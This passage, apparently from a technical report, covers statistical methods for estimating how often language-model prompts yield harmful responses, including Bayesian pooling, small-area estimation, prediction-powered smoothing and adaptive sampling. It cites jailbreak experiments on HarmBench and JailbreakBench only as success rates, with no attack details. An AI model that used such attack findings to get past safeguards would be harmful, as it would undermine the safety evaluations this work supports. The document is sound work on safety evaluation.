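If failure probabilities follow Beta(0.1, 9.9), about 62 of the 1,000 prompts will have exactly one failure in 20 responses and about 896 will have none in the first 19. The formula gives 62/(20 × 896), or 0.35%. This works because a single failure is equally likely to occur at any of the 20 positions, so about 3.1 of the 62 prompts fail only on the last response. Those 3.1 are 0.35% of the 896 prompts with no failures in the first 19. The formula doesn't assume a particular distribution of failure probabilities, but it needs enough prompts with exactly one failure. With 50 prompts instead of 1,000, the expected number of such prompts is about three.

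Most evaluators now assume a beta distribution and choose the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. Under the model, a prompt has k failures in n responses with probability

C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n and B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta curve's area equal to one. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all prompts and maximises the product. It is important to fit the counts and not the observed fractions k/n. With small n, the fractions vary more than the true probabilities do, because they include sampling noise. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show that an earlier method, which sorted the fractions into bins and fitted a beta curve to those, put too much weight near zero.

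The fit can be good even with few responses per prompt. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, simulated 159 prompts with a true prior of Beta(0.4, 4). Estimates of a and b from 50 responses per prompt were almost as precise as those from 1,000. But that prior has a mean of 9%. If the mean were 0.01%, 50 responses to each of 159 prompts would usually contain at most one failure in total, which is too few to estimate a and b.

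Empirical Bayes treats the fitted a and b as if they were exact. This does little harm when there are thousands of prompts and plenty of failures, but when there are few of either, it makes the upper limits too low. A full hierarchical model puts a prior on a and b and averages over the pairs that fit the data. Suppose Beta(0.1, 9.9) and Beta(0.02, 1.98) are equally plausible given the other prompts' counts. After 20 safe responses, the averaged estimate is 0.21% and the 95% upper limit is about 1.2%. An evaluator who picked Beta(0.02, 1.98) because it fit slightly better would have reported an upper limit of 0.21%.

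*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's framework for partial-pooling models. It treats evaluation data as nested, with repeated responses grouped by question, questions by subdomain and subdomains by domain, often for several language models at once. The framework estimates all the levels together, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark also lowers the estimate for another. It uses log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which makes it easy to add effects for the language model, the domain or the testing conditions. It is meant for evaluations with fewer than about 20 data points, where the usual significance tests are unreliable. A Python package of the same name analyses logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. The framework would suit harmful prompts grouped by topic, though its main motivation is measuring capabilities.

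Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, tested how much a well-chosen prior helps predict AI systems' benchmark results from at most 31 observed outcomes. They took the prior mean from about 17.7 million public evaluation responses and tried concentrations from 0.5 to 32. A concentration of 2 gave the lowest prediction error, and 32 gave an error 14% higher. But the prior mean taken from public data did no better than a prior mean of 50%.

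That last result probably doesn't carry over to rare failures. The average success rate in the public data was about 51%, so a prior mean of 50% was already a good guess. With a concentration of 2 and 20 responses, changing the prior mean from 50% to 1% lowers the estimate by 4.5 percentage points. That difference would matter little on a benchmark where systems succeed half the time, but it is 45 times the true failure rate of a prompt that fails once in 1,000 tries.

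### What the counts cannot determine

Even with pooling, testing more prompts cannot distinguish two distributions of the failure probability p that have the same first n moments, where n is the number of responses per prompt. For a randomly chosen prompt, the probability of k failures in n responses is C(n, k) times the average of p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) over the distribution of p. Multiplied out, this expression contains no power of p higher than n. The expected counts therefore depend only on the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ, which are the first n moments.

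A small example uses two responses per prompt:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky prompts | 10% of the set, each failing 10% of the time | 10.18% of the set, each failing 9.91% of the time |
| All other prompts | Fail once in 10,000 tries | Fail once in a million tries |
| Prompts with no failure, per 100,000 | 98,082 | 98,082 |
| Prompts with one failure, per 100,000 | 1,818 | 1,818 |
| Prompts with two failures, per 100,000 | 100 | 100 |

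Most prompts in set A are a hundred times more likely to fail than most prompts in set B, but the expected counts are the same. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) gives the general rule that n responses per prompt provide n independent frequencies, while a set with G groups has 2G − 1 unknowns. Two groups have three unknowns, so they need at least three responses per prompt. A third response would make sets A and B distinguishable in principle, but the difference is so small that detecting it would take hundreds of millions of prompts.

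Estimates of how failure probabilities are distributed across prompts improve slowly as the number of responses per prompt, t, grows. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) gives a method that recovers the whole distribution with an error of order 1/t, where the error is the average distance the estimated probabilities would have to move to match the true ones. For 20 responses, 1/t is 5 percentage points. That is about 500 times the difference between a set in which every prompt fails once in 10,000 tries and one in which every prompt fails once in a million, which is about 0.01 percentage points, so the guarantee is too loose to distinguish them. The guarantee covers every possible distribution, so a particular set may allow better estimates.

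The expected numbers of failures lead to the same conclusion. With 20 responses each, 900 prompts at 10⁻⁴ produce 1.8 failures in total on average, and 900 prompts at 10⁻⁶ produce 0.02. If riskier prompts in the same set add about 60 prompts with a single failure, that count varies by about eight by chance, which is too much for the 1.8 to be noticeable.

*Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) notes that researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming either a fixed number of groups or a standard curve such as the beta distribution. Under a beta distribution, the share of prompts with a failure probability below x shrinks in proportion to x^a as x approaches zero. The evaluator can estimate a only from prompts that fail often enough to be caught. The assumed curve then uses the same a to determine how many prompts lie below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶, which the counts alone cannot show.

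This can give absurd results. After 20 safe responses, a Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior gives a posterior median failure probability of about 1 in 50,000. With a Beta(0.02, 1.98) prior, the median is about 2 in 10¹⁷. Twenty responses can't justify an estimate that small, and no experiment with a language model could check it.

Kazdan and colleagues show how the mistake affects a forecast, using a simulated set in which half the problems have a 30% success rate and the rest are impossible. With few attempts per problem, their method cannot separate impossible problems from hard ones, and it overestimates the share that 1,000 attempts would solve. If successes are harmful answers, the same error overstates the risk. The error can also understate the risk, when a beta curve assigns rates far below 10⁻⁶ to prompts that actually fail once in 10,000 tries.

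The counts determine the average failure probability of the clean prompts, as Robbins's formula shows. An evaluator with 896 clean prompts and an average of 0.35% can expect about three of them to fail if each is sampled once more. The evaluator still doesn't know whether the risk is spread evenly over the 896 prompts or concentrated in a handful. The average is therefore useful for forecasting near-term failures across the group, but much less useful for a claim about any one prompt.

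### Dangerous prompts in a mostly safe set

A prompt that fails 20% of the time will show four failures in 20 responses on average. With a Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior, four failures give an estimate of 4.1/30, or 13.7%. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has the same mean but assumes that prompts are much more alike, the estimate is 5/120, or 4.2%. Pooling lowers the average error over the set but increases the error for the few prompts that differ most from the rest, which may be the ones a safety evaluation most needs to find.

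A single beta curve has to describe both the safe majority of prompts and the exceptions. A mixture prior gives each group its own curve. For instance, 98% of prompts might come from Beta(1, 199), with a mean of 0.5%, and 2% from Beta(2, 6), with a mean of 25%. The overall mean is still about 1%. The evaluator updates each curve as before, and also updates the probability that the prompt belongs to each group, based on how well that group's curve explains the observed number of failures.

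| Failures in 20 responses | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | Mixture | Probability that the prompt is in the risky group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33% | 0.46% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 13.7% | 21.0% | 98% |

The mixture hardly shrinks the estimate for the prompt with four failures, because four failures are very unlikely in the safe group. But it shrinks the estimate for a prompt with one failure more than the single beta does. A prompt that fails 20% of the time has a 7% chance of producing at most one failure in 20 responses, and the mixture would then make it look fairly safe. No prior can correct the estimate for a dangerous prompt whose sample happens to look ordinary, so the solution is to draw more responses.

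Hierarchical models often assume that the log-odds of failure follow a normal distribution across prompts. This makes extreme failure rates so improbable that the estimate for a prompt with many observed failures is pulled strongly toward the average. A prior with heavier tails, such as a Student's t distribution, allows occasional extremes, so the estimate stays closer to the prompt's observed rate.

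The second curve in a mixture is hard to justify. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fitted one to four beta components to results on reasoning benchmarks and selected the number with a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. In 95% of the fits, they selected a single component. Even on a benchmark of 3,600 questions, the selected fits never had more than one component with five responses per question, although three quarters had at least two with 35 or more responses. They also point out that a mixture of H components has 3H − 1 parameters, so five responses per prompt can support at most two components. An evaluator with a small sampling budget who wants to protect outliers may therefore have to add the risky group on the basis of earlier evaluations, because the new counts alone will seldom justify it.

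Some researchers instead adjust the low end of the distribution by adding a group of prompts whose probability is exactly zero. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (2026), compared standard empirical Bayes priors on three coding benchmarks and found the zero group particularly informative where many tasks had success rates near zero. Using a zero group to estimate failure probabilities requires some caution, because under ordinary sampling almost every prompt can fail in principle.

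### Tests against larger samples

Researchers have mostly tested pooling on pass@k, the average chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If "success" means a harmful answer, pass@1000 is the expected share of prompts that fail at least once in 1,000 responses. The simplest estimate substitutes each prompt's observed success rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)^1000 and averages the results. This estimate is too low because every prompt without an observed success contributes zero.

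Tironi and colleagues used 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 recorded attempts per task. They estimated pass@60 from subsets of the attempts and compared the results with estimates from all 80. The table gives their average errors, in percentage points, for sets of 30 competition mathematics tasks and for the 3,600 graduate-level questions.

| Attempts per task | Mathematics, observed rates | Mathematics, beta mixture | Graduate questions, observed rates | Graduate questions, beta mixture |
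|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 11.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

With five attempts, pooling cuts the error by more than half in mathematics and by a factor of eleven on the graduate questions. The larger number of graduate questions probably helps because it gives a better estimate of the prior, but the models and the difficulty also differ. With 60 attempts, pooling no longer reduces the error in mathematics.

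At that point, a better estimator that needs no prior is also available. It calculates the share of all possible groups of 60 recorded attempts that contain at least one success, so it requires at least 60 attempts per task. Its error was 1.2 points in mathematics and 0.09 on the graduate questions, both lower than the mixture's. Tironi and colleagues recommend it when there are at least as many recorded attempts as the forecast covers, and the mixture for longer forecasts. Pooling also leaves considerable uncertainty in small sets of tasks. With 30 tasks and five attempts each, the paper's 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide.

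Kazdan and colleagues used a much larger reference sample of 10,000 attempts per task. The tasks were coding and mathematics benchmark problems and harmful requests from AdvBench. They compared a beta-binomial fit with the binned beta fit and with a straight line fitted to the pass@k curve on logarithmic scales. The beta-binomial forecasts were closest to the reference across models and datasets. The straight line often predicted success rates above 100%, and the binned fit was consistently too low for large k. Part of the improvement may have come from allocating extra attempts to the hardest tasks, but they found the effect of this allocation difficult to isolate on the real data.

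They also report a very large advantage on simulated data. With 64 tasks and 256 attempts in total, the mean squared error for pass@1000 was 0.000017 for the beta-binomial fit and 0.030 for the binned fit, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.4 and 17 percentage points. But the simulated success rates were uniform between 0 and 1, which is a Beta(1, 1) distribution, so the fitted model had exactly the right shape. An evaluator cannot count on this with real prompts.

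Most of these tests concern coding, mathematics and science questions. In the largest test on harmful requests, Feng and colleagues attacked two models with three jailbreaking methods, using 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for observed rates. The error rose only slightly with as few as 80 of the requests.

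However, harmful answers were common under these attacks, with 72% to 100% of requests succeeding within 1,000 attempts, depending on the attack, the model and the judge. The attacks could also reword a request at each attempt, so the underlying probability is for a request under a given attack method, not for one exact prompt.

The AIRBench counts from Broadwater and Broadwater allow a rough check on fixed prompts with lower failure rates. For Qwen, Beta(0.044, 0.55) matches both the average failure rate of 7.5% and the 771 prompts that failed at least once in five responses. This prior predicts that about 1,460 prompts will fail at least once in 150 responses, and 1,554 actually did. For Gemma, which failed far less often, the same calculation predicts about 210 prompts, and the actual number was 290.

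Pooling clearly improves the forecasts here, since the observed rates from five responses would have predicted only 771 and 84. But both pooled forecasts are still too low, and the one for Gemma, the safer model, is too low by more than a quarter. Chance may explain part of Gemma's error, because the fit rests on only 84 prompts with failures. The true distribution may also have more prompts with failure probabilities around 1% than a beta curve allows.

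All of these comparisons concern totals for a set of prompts. A method can forecast totals well and still give poor estimates for individual prompts, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The section on calibration covers whether the posterior limits contain individual failure probabilities as often as they should. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure probabilities below 10⁻⁴ with reference samples of 10,000 attempts, so their results don't directly support pooled estimates in that range.

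### Choosing which prompts to pool

The model treats prompts as interchangeable apart from their failure counts, so the choice of prompts affects every estimate. Suppose an evaluator adds 9,000 harmless questions that never fail to the 1,000 prompts in the example above. There are still 62 prompts with exactly one failure, but 9,896 are now clean after 19 responses. Robbins's formula now gives 62/(20 × 9,896), or 0.03%, down from 0.35%. The estimate for a clean prompt about explosives falls by a factor of eleven, even though that prompt and its responses are unchanged.

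The formula correctly gives 0.03% as the average for all the clean prompts in the enlarged set. That average is a poor estimate for the prompt about explosives, because the evaluator knows that this prompt is not typical of the set. A developer who wanted low estimates could get them by adding easy prompts to the evaluation.

A narrower comparison group avoids the problem but contains fewer prompts. *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* (2026) uses such a group to predict how often a prompt will perform a task correctly. The method searches a collection for tasks with similar text, builds a mixture of beta distributions from the results on those tasks, and updates each component with the outcomes observed so far. A prior from the whole collection was poorly calibrated for the individual task, and without a collection the first few outcomes could badly distort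 the estimate. For harmful prompts, similar wording may be an unreliable basis for grouping, because paraphrases of one request can differ enormously in failure probability. An evaluator can also keep the whole set and let the prior mean depend on known features of each prompt, such as its topic.

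## Small-area estimation with prompt features, and where to sample next

A prompt's topic, wording and resemblance to prompts that have already failed give some idea of its risk before anyone samples a response. Survey statisticians face a similar situation when they need to estimate a rate for a district they know a lot about but where they interviewed only a few people. They use small-area estimation, which combines each district's survey responses with a prediction from its known features.

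In a typical case, Wakefield, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation*, used Zambia's 2018 Demographic and Health Survey to study wasting (low weight for height) among children under five. The survey visited 545 clusters of households, which was plenty for a national estimate of 4.2% (95% interval 3.6% to 4.8%). But Zambia has 115 districts, so the average district had fewer than five clusters, and three had none. Statistics Canada considers an estimate too unreliable to publish if its relative standard error is above 33.3%, and the estimates for 69 districts were above that limit.

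An evaluator with thousands of prompts and a few responses to each has much the same problem, with either a prompt or a category of prompts in place of the district.

| Survey | Prompt as the area | Category as the area |
|---|---|---|
| District | One prompt | All prompts of one type |
| Person interviewed | One response to the prompt | One response to any prompt in the category |
| Rate wanted | The prompt's failure probability | The category's average failure probability |
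| Known features | Topic, wording, similarity to other prompts | The category's average score from a cheap judge |

### The Fay–Herriot model

The standard model dates from 1979, when Fay and Herriot estimated income per head in small places with the help of housing data and tax records, as Sen, Hirose and Lahiri (2025), in *Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation*, recount. A US programme uses it for county poverty estimates, according to *The Two Cultures of Prevalence Mapping* (2021). Applied to prompts, it has two lines:

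z_i ~ Normal(p_i, d_i)

p_i = m_i + v_i, with v_i ~ Normal(0, s²).

Here z_i is the prompt's frequency estimate, and d_i is the variance of its sampling error. The prediction m_i comes from a regression of failure rates on features, fitted to all the prompts together. The term v_i is the amount by which the prompt departs from what its features suggest, and s² measures how large these departures usually are. The resulting estimate is a weighted average of the data and the prediction:

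w_i × z_i + (1 − w_i) × m_i, where w_i = s²/(s² + d_i).

Suppose the features predict a failure rate of 4%, and prompts' true rates typically differ from the predicted rates by 2 percentage points, so s² = 0.0004. A prompt that fails 10 times in 100 responses has an estimated sampling variance of 0.1 × 0.9/100 = 0.0009. The weight on its observed rate is 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.0009), or 0.31, and the estimate is 5.8%. If it fails 100 times in 1,000 responses, the weight rises to 0.82 and the estimate to 8.9%.

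Without features, m_i is the same for every prompt and the model is another form of partial pooling. Good features make s² smaller, so noisy estimates move further towards a prediction that is also more accurate.

### Why zero failures break the model

The formula treats d_i as known, but the evaluator has to estimate it, usually from the prompt's own responses. If none of them fail, the estimated variance is zero and the weight is 1. The final estimate is then the observed frequency of zero, with no shrinkage, as if the prompt's failure probability were known perfectly.

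The table continues the example, with a prediction of 4% and s² = 0.0004. The last column calculates the variance from the predicted rate instead, as m_i(1 − m_i)/n.

| Failures | Weight, variance from own responses | Estimate | Estimate, variance from predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 1 | 0% | 3.9% |
| 0 of 20 | 1 | 0% | 3.3% |
| 0 of 100 | 1 | 0% | 2.0% |
| 1 of 20 | 0.14 | 4.1% | 4.2% |

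In the standard form, three safe responses are enough to lower the estimate from 4% to zero, while the estimate for a prompt with one failure in 20 stays close to the prediction. The same problem affects prompts with a few failures, but less severely. A sample that happens to contain fewer failures than expected has a lower estimated variance, so it gets more weight. The errors therefore tend to make prompts look safer than they are.

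In the Zambian survey, 24 of the 115 districts had no usable variance estimate. The problem would be far worse for rare failures. In Broadwater and Broadwater's AIRBench study, after five responses per prompt, 86% of prompts had no failures for Qwen and 98.5% had none for Gemma. Modelling the log-odds of the observed rate does not help, because the log-odds of zero is minus infinity. *Small Area Estimation of Health Outcomes* (2020) lists this and unreliable variances as the two practical difficulties with the approach.

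One repair is to smooth the variances, as in the table's last column. Survey statisticians do this with a generalized variance function, which predicts an area's variance from its estimated rate and sometimes other features. Wakefield and colleagues instead add a small imaginary sample to the real data so that the variance can't be zero. *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025) did this for 12 of 300 areas, adding one "phantom" cluster to each, with the rate of the larger region around it. For prompts, the equivalent would be to add a few imaginary responses that fail at the topic's average rate.

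Smoothing fixes the weight but keeps the assumption that a prompt's observed failure rate is normally distributed. With this few samples, the distribution is far from normal when failures are rare. If a prompt fails 1% of the time, 82% of samples of 20 responses give an observed rate of 0, and the rest give 5% or more.

A better repair for single prompts is to model the counts directly:

k_i ~ Binomial(n_i, p_i), and log(p_i/(1 − p_i)) = m_i + v_i,

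where m_i is now a prediction on the log-odds scale. Twenty safe responses enter the calculation as (1 − p_i)²⁰, and nobody has to estimate a variance for them. *A Computationally Efficient Approach to Fully Bayesian Benchmarking* (2022) recommends the same step for surveys whose data are too sparse for the Fay–Herriot model.

The log-odds version needs a computer, but a beta-binomial model whose prior mean depends on the features behaves similarly and can be calculated by hand. Suppose the features predict a failure rate of 3% for one prompt and 0.1% for another, and the prior's concentration is 10. After 20 safe responses to each prompt, the estimates are 1% and 0.03%. If one of the 20 responses to each prompt is a failure instead, the estimates are 4.3% and 3.4%. The features therefore matter most for prompts without observed failures, where 20 responses provide little evidence about whether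 the prediction was right.

The third repair is to estimate failure rates by category. AIRBench has 314 intent categories, so an average category contains about 18 prompts and, at five responses each, about 91 responses. Qwen would average about seven failures per category, enough for a usable variance in most of them. Gemma would average about 0.6, so many categories would still have none. The 91 responses contain less information than 91 responses to different prompts, because responses to the same prompt resemble each other. Survey samples have a similar problem, and *A spatial variance-smoothing area level model for small area estimation* (2022) describes binomial models that replace the number of observations with a smaller "effective" number.

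Estimating a category's average failure rate also doesn't tell us how often each prompt fails, because the average can be low even when a few prompts fail often, as in the lumpy set described earlier.

### Exceptional prompts

Even with correct variances, the Fay–Herriot weight depends only on s² and d_i, not on how far the observed rate lies from the prediction. Bhadra and Polson (2026) point out in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* that the model therefore shrinks a truly unusual area by the same fraction as one with a noisy sample.

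A prompt might fail 40 times in 100 responses when its features predict a failure rate of 4%. The observed rate has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, so it is more than seven standard errors from the prediction, and chance can't explain the gap. But the estimated sampling variance is 0.0024, which gives the observed rate a weight of 0.14 and produces an estimate of 9.1%. In this case the model shrinks a dangerous prompt's estimate towards the prediction more than an ordinary prompt's, because the sampling variance grows as the failure rate rises towards one half.

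Bhadra and Polson use the horseshoe prior, which replaces the single s² with a separate scale for each area, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. This pulls the estimates for ordinary areas strongly towards their predictions but barely changes the estimates for clear exceptions. For an area far from its prediction, the estimate is approximately z_i − 2d_i/(z_i − m_i), which gives 38.7% for the prompt above.

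The best choice depends on how the areas differ. Bhadra and Polson analysed lip cancer rates in Scottish districts. A model that smoothed each district towards its neighbours predicted held-out districts best, but the horseshoe prior identified the exceptional districts that smoothing hid. Neither approach can find an exception that does not appear in the data, and the same is true of the mixture priors in the previous section.

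### Prediction-powered smoothing

Features can also describe single responses. An automatic judge can score every response in a large collection, while people label only a sample. Prediction-powered inference averages the judge's scores over the whole collection, then adds the average difference (human label minus judge score) in the labelled sample. Suppose a judge flags 3% of 1,000 responses as harmful. In a random sample of 100, it flags two and people flag three. The judge's rate in the sample is therefore 1 percentage point too low, and the corrected estimate is 4%.

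The correction removes systematic error but adds noise, so with a poor judge the estimate can be worse than one made from the labels alone. A regression version multiplies the judge's contribution by a slope estimated from the data. If the judge's scores are useless, the slope falls towards zero.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, apply the Fay–Herriot model to these corrected estimates. The predictions make each category's own estimate more precise, and their category average serves as a feature in the regression. An extended version also shares information among related categories, such as task types from the same benchmark.

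In the main test, the researchers estimated Phi-4's accuracy on each of 34 task types from a 10% sample of 9,324 questions, or about 27 questions per type. They knew the true accuracies because they had Phi-4's result on every question. They repeated the sampling 100 times with three kinds of prediction that take little compute: the answers of an earlier mathematics model, the answers of a small general model, and the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. The table gives typical errors (root mean square) in percentage points.

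| Estimator | Mathematics model | Small general model | Share of earlier models correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered, no tuning | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned slope | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Fay–Herriot on labels, with feature | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| The same, with related task types | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

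Pooling without any feature reduced the error only from 8.2 to 8.0 points, probably because the task types differ so much in difficulty that their common average is a poor estimate of the accuracy on any one of them. Most of the improvement came from the features, especially the third, which correlated 0.61 with Phi-4's results, compared with 0.31 and 0.33 for the other two. For every method in the table, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 93% to 95% of the time.

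A second test used 68,371 chatbot responses that 1,500 people had rated from 1 to 100. The researchers estimated the average rating in each of 63 categories from a 10% sample. A small model predicted all the ratings for about six dollars. Smoothing with those predictions and basic facts about each response, such as its length, reduced the typical error from 2.5 points to 1.5, with 94% coverage. Cross-validation can help an evaluator choose among such estimators without knowing the true values (discussed in the section on calibration).

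These results depend on random sampling. When Kawano and colleagues sampled user-rejected responses about twice as often as others and didn't account for this in the analysis, their estimates stayed biased however many labels they used, and coverage fell well below 95%. Safety teams often label conversations that users or filters have flagged, which creates the same problem unless the analysis corrects for the uneven sampling.

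The tests provide little evidence about rare failures, because Phi-4's wrong answers were common enough that a sample of 27 questions usually contained some. The researchers removed one task type that Phi-4 answered perfectly. In each repetition, they also dropped any type whose sampled labels all agreed, which affected an average of 0.6 of the 34 types. In a safety evaluation with a 1% failure rate, 76% of samples of 27 responses would contain no failure, so the same rule would drop most categories. The method also estimates category averages, not the failure probabilities of single prompts.

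Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) had already applied the underlying idea to language models in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. They used empirical Bayes to combine each subgroup's direct estimate with a regression prediction. The combined estimate was consistently more precise than either one alone, and in large subgroups it agreed with the direct estimate. Kawano and colleagues note that the Fay–Herriot model is a linear special case of this approach.

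### Clusters of similar prompts

If a benchmark has no useful categories, an evaluator can form some from the text of its prompts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so similar texts get similar lists. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by the similarity of their embeddings and assign the same success rate to every prompt in a cluster. Their model averages over many possible numbers of clusters, giving more weight to those that explain the results well.

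They tested the cluster model on four sets of attack prompts and two small language models, with 25 responses per prompt. When they predicted results for held-out prompts, clustering reduced the average error by 4% to 73% compared with models that gave all prompts one rate or each prompt its own. In the set with the fewest successful attacks, the observed average success rate for one of the language models was 4%. The cluster model estimated 5%, while separate uniform priors gave 7% because each prompt's prior pulled its estimate towards 50%.

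The shared rate can be badly wrong for a single prompt. Suppose a cluster contains 25 wordings of one request, of which one fails 19% of the time and the others one time in a million, a gap as wide as the one in Angell and colleagues' paraphrase experiment. The shared rate would be about 0.76%, which is 25 times too low for the dangerous wording and thousands of times too high for the others. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest extending the model to let rates vary within clusters. It would then be a form of partial pooling with clusters as groups, and could estimate rates for single prompts.

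### Ranking prompts for further sampling

Sometimes an evaluator only needs a good idea of which prompts to sample next, rather than an estimate for every prompt. To test whether features can help with this, Broadwater and Broadwater took the AIRBench prompts that had produced no failure in five responses, ranked them by predicted risk, and checked which ones failed at least once in the separate run of 150 responses. They call these cases hidden failures. Qwen had the 790 mentioned earlier, and Gemma had 214 among 5,610 prompts.

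The predictions came from XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its inputs were each prompt's embedding and 35 simple text features, such as length and readability, and it was trained only on the five-response results. The researchers scored every prompt with a version trained on other intent categories, so the model could not do well by matching near-copies from the same category. They compared it with simpler rules, two of which only look up the most similar failed prompts.

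| Ranking method | Qwen: hidden failures in top 493 | Gemma: hidden failures in top 561 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 79 expected | 21 expected |
| Longest prompts first | 65 | 35 |
| Share of 20 nearest prompts that had failed | 183 | 39 |
| Average similarity to 5 nearest failed prompts | 190 | 36 |
| XGBoost, embedding and text | 201 | 40 |
| XGBoost, all features | 198 | 44 |

The top tenth of the main XGBoost ranking contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with the 10% expected in a random tenth. The neighbour rules found nearly as many, and for Gemma the 20-neighbour rule found one fewer than XGBoost. An evaluator could reasonably start with such a rule, which needs only embeddings and the first round of results. A second benchmark, StrongREJECT, provides little evidence because only two hidden failures existed with a basic safety prompt, of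 which the ranking found one.

Three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures, and more than four fifths of Gemma's, ranked outside the top tenth, so a low rank is weak evidence of safety. The researchers did not calibrate the scores and do not interpret them as failure probabilities. An evaluator who wants probabilities could fit a binomial model to the counts, with the score as a feature, to estimate how failure rates change with the score.

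The experiment also covers only moderately rare failures. A prompt with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ has a 1.5% chance of failing at least once in 150 responses, so nearly all such prompts counted as clean. Most of the prompts the ranking found fail about once in 100 tries. The same features may or may not predict failures a hundred times rarer.

### Choosing the next prompt as results arrive

Broadwater and Broadwater rank the prompts once, while Kher and colleagues choose which prompt to sample next after every response. Kher and colleagues use a separate beta posterior for each prompt and try to count the prompts whose failure probability is below some threshold. They calculate how much one more response to each prompt is expected to reduce the uncertainty in that count, then sample the prompt with the largest expected reduction.

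Suppose the threshold is 10% and the prior is uniform. If one prompt has produced five responses, all safe, the posterior probability that it is above the threshold is still 53%. If another has produced 60, all safe, that probability is 0.2%. The next sample should go to the first prompt, but equal allocation would give both prompts the same number of samples.

On two benchmarks of multi-step tasks, this rule needed 43% to 44% fewer responses than equal allocation, and on a benchmark of chatbot comparisons it needed less than half as many. But on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, it needed almost as many responses as equal allocation when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate. Most requests had refusal rates above 95%, and confirming this took many responses per request, so the rule had no small group of uncertain prompts to concentrate on. With thresholds of 80% or lower, a few responses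 settled most prompts, and the rule needed 54% to 84% fewer responses than equal allocation.

A search for rare failures resembles the case where adaptive allocation saves nothing. For each safe prompt in the set, it takes nearly 30,000 safe responses to show from that prompt's responses alone that its failure probability is below 10⁻⁴. Adaptive allocation can save responses on prompts that fail early, but it can't reduce the number the other prompts need. Any large saving would have to come from shared information, such as features or the results of similar prompts.

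Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, use features to help choose which scenario to run next. They replayed 824 recorded runs of an airline customer-service agent on 70 scenarios and scored the consequences of each failure from 1 to 5. After every run, a regression predicted each scenario's failure rate from features such as whether it involved a payment. The method counted this prediction as two extra observations in the scenario's beta posterior. It then drew a random failure rate from each posterior (Thompson sampling) and ran the scenario with the highest product of failure rate and consequence score. With 50 runs, it collected 86% of the highest possible total score, compared with 25% for equal allocation. Without features it collected 82%, so most of the gain came from the consequence scores and the results of earlier runs. The advantage over equal allocation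 shrank as the number of runs approached 824.

The total averaged 215 points, and no failure scores more than five, so on average at least 43 of the 50 runs failed. The method earned its score largely by returning to scenarios already known to fail often. This is useful for collecting examples of serious failures. An evaluator who wants to find new or rare ones should reward the first failure of each prompt and give little or no credit for repeats.

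### Bias from stopping rules

Once a prompt has failed, it is tempting to record the failure and move on. But the frequency estimate is then biased, because the sample always ends on a failure. If a prompt has failure probability p and the first failure comes on response N, the estimate is 1/N, and its average over many repetitions is

p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p).

For p = 1% this is 4.7%, and for p = 10⁻⁴ it is about nine times the true value. Waiting for more failures reduces the bias, and with 30 failures the estimate is only about 3% too high. If the evaluator waits for at least two failures, subtracting one from both the number of failures and the number of responses before dividing removes the bias.

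For a whole set of prompts, the bias can go either way, depending on how the results are combined. Suppose 98 prompts never fail and two fail half the time, so the true average is 1%. The evaluator samples each prompt until it fails or reaches 20 responses. Averaging the 100 per-prompt failure frequencies gives about 1.4%. Dividing all failures by all responses gives only about 0.1%, because sampling stops after an average of two responses on each of the two failing prompts, so they contribute very few of the total responses.

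A prompt with no failures in 20 responses still has the usual upper bound of 13.9% on its failure probability, because stopping at a failure does not change the chance of getting 20 responses without one.

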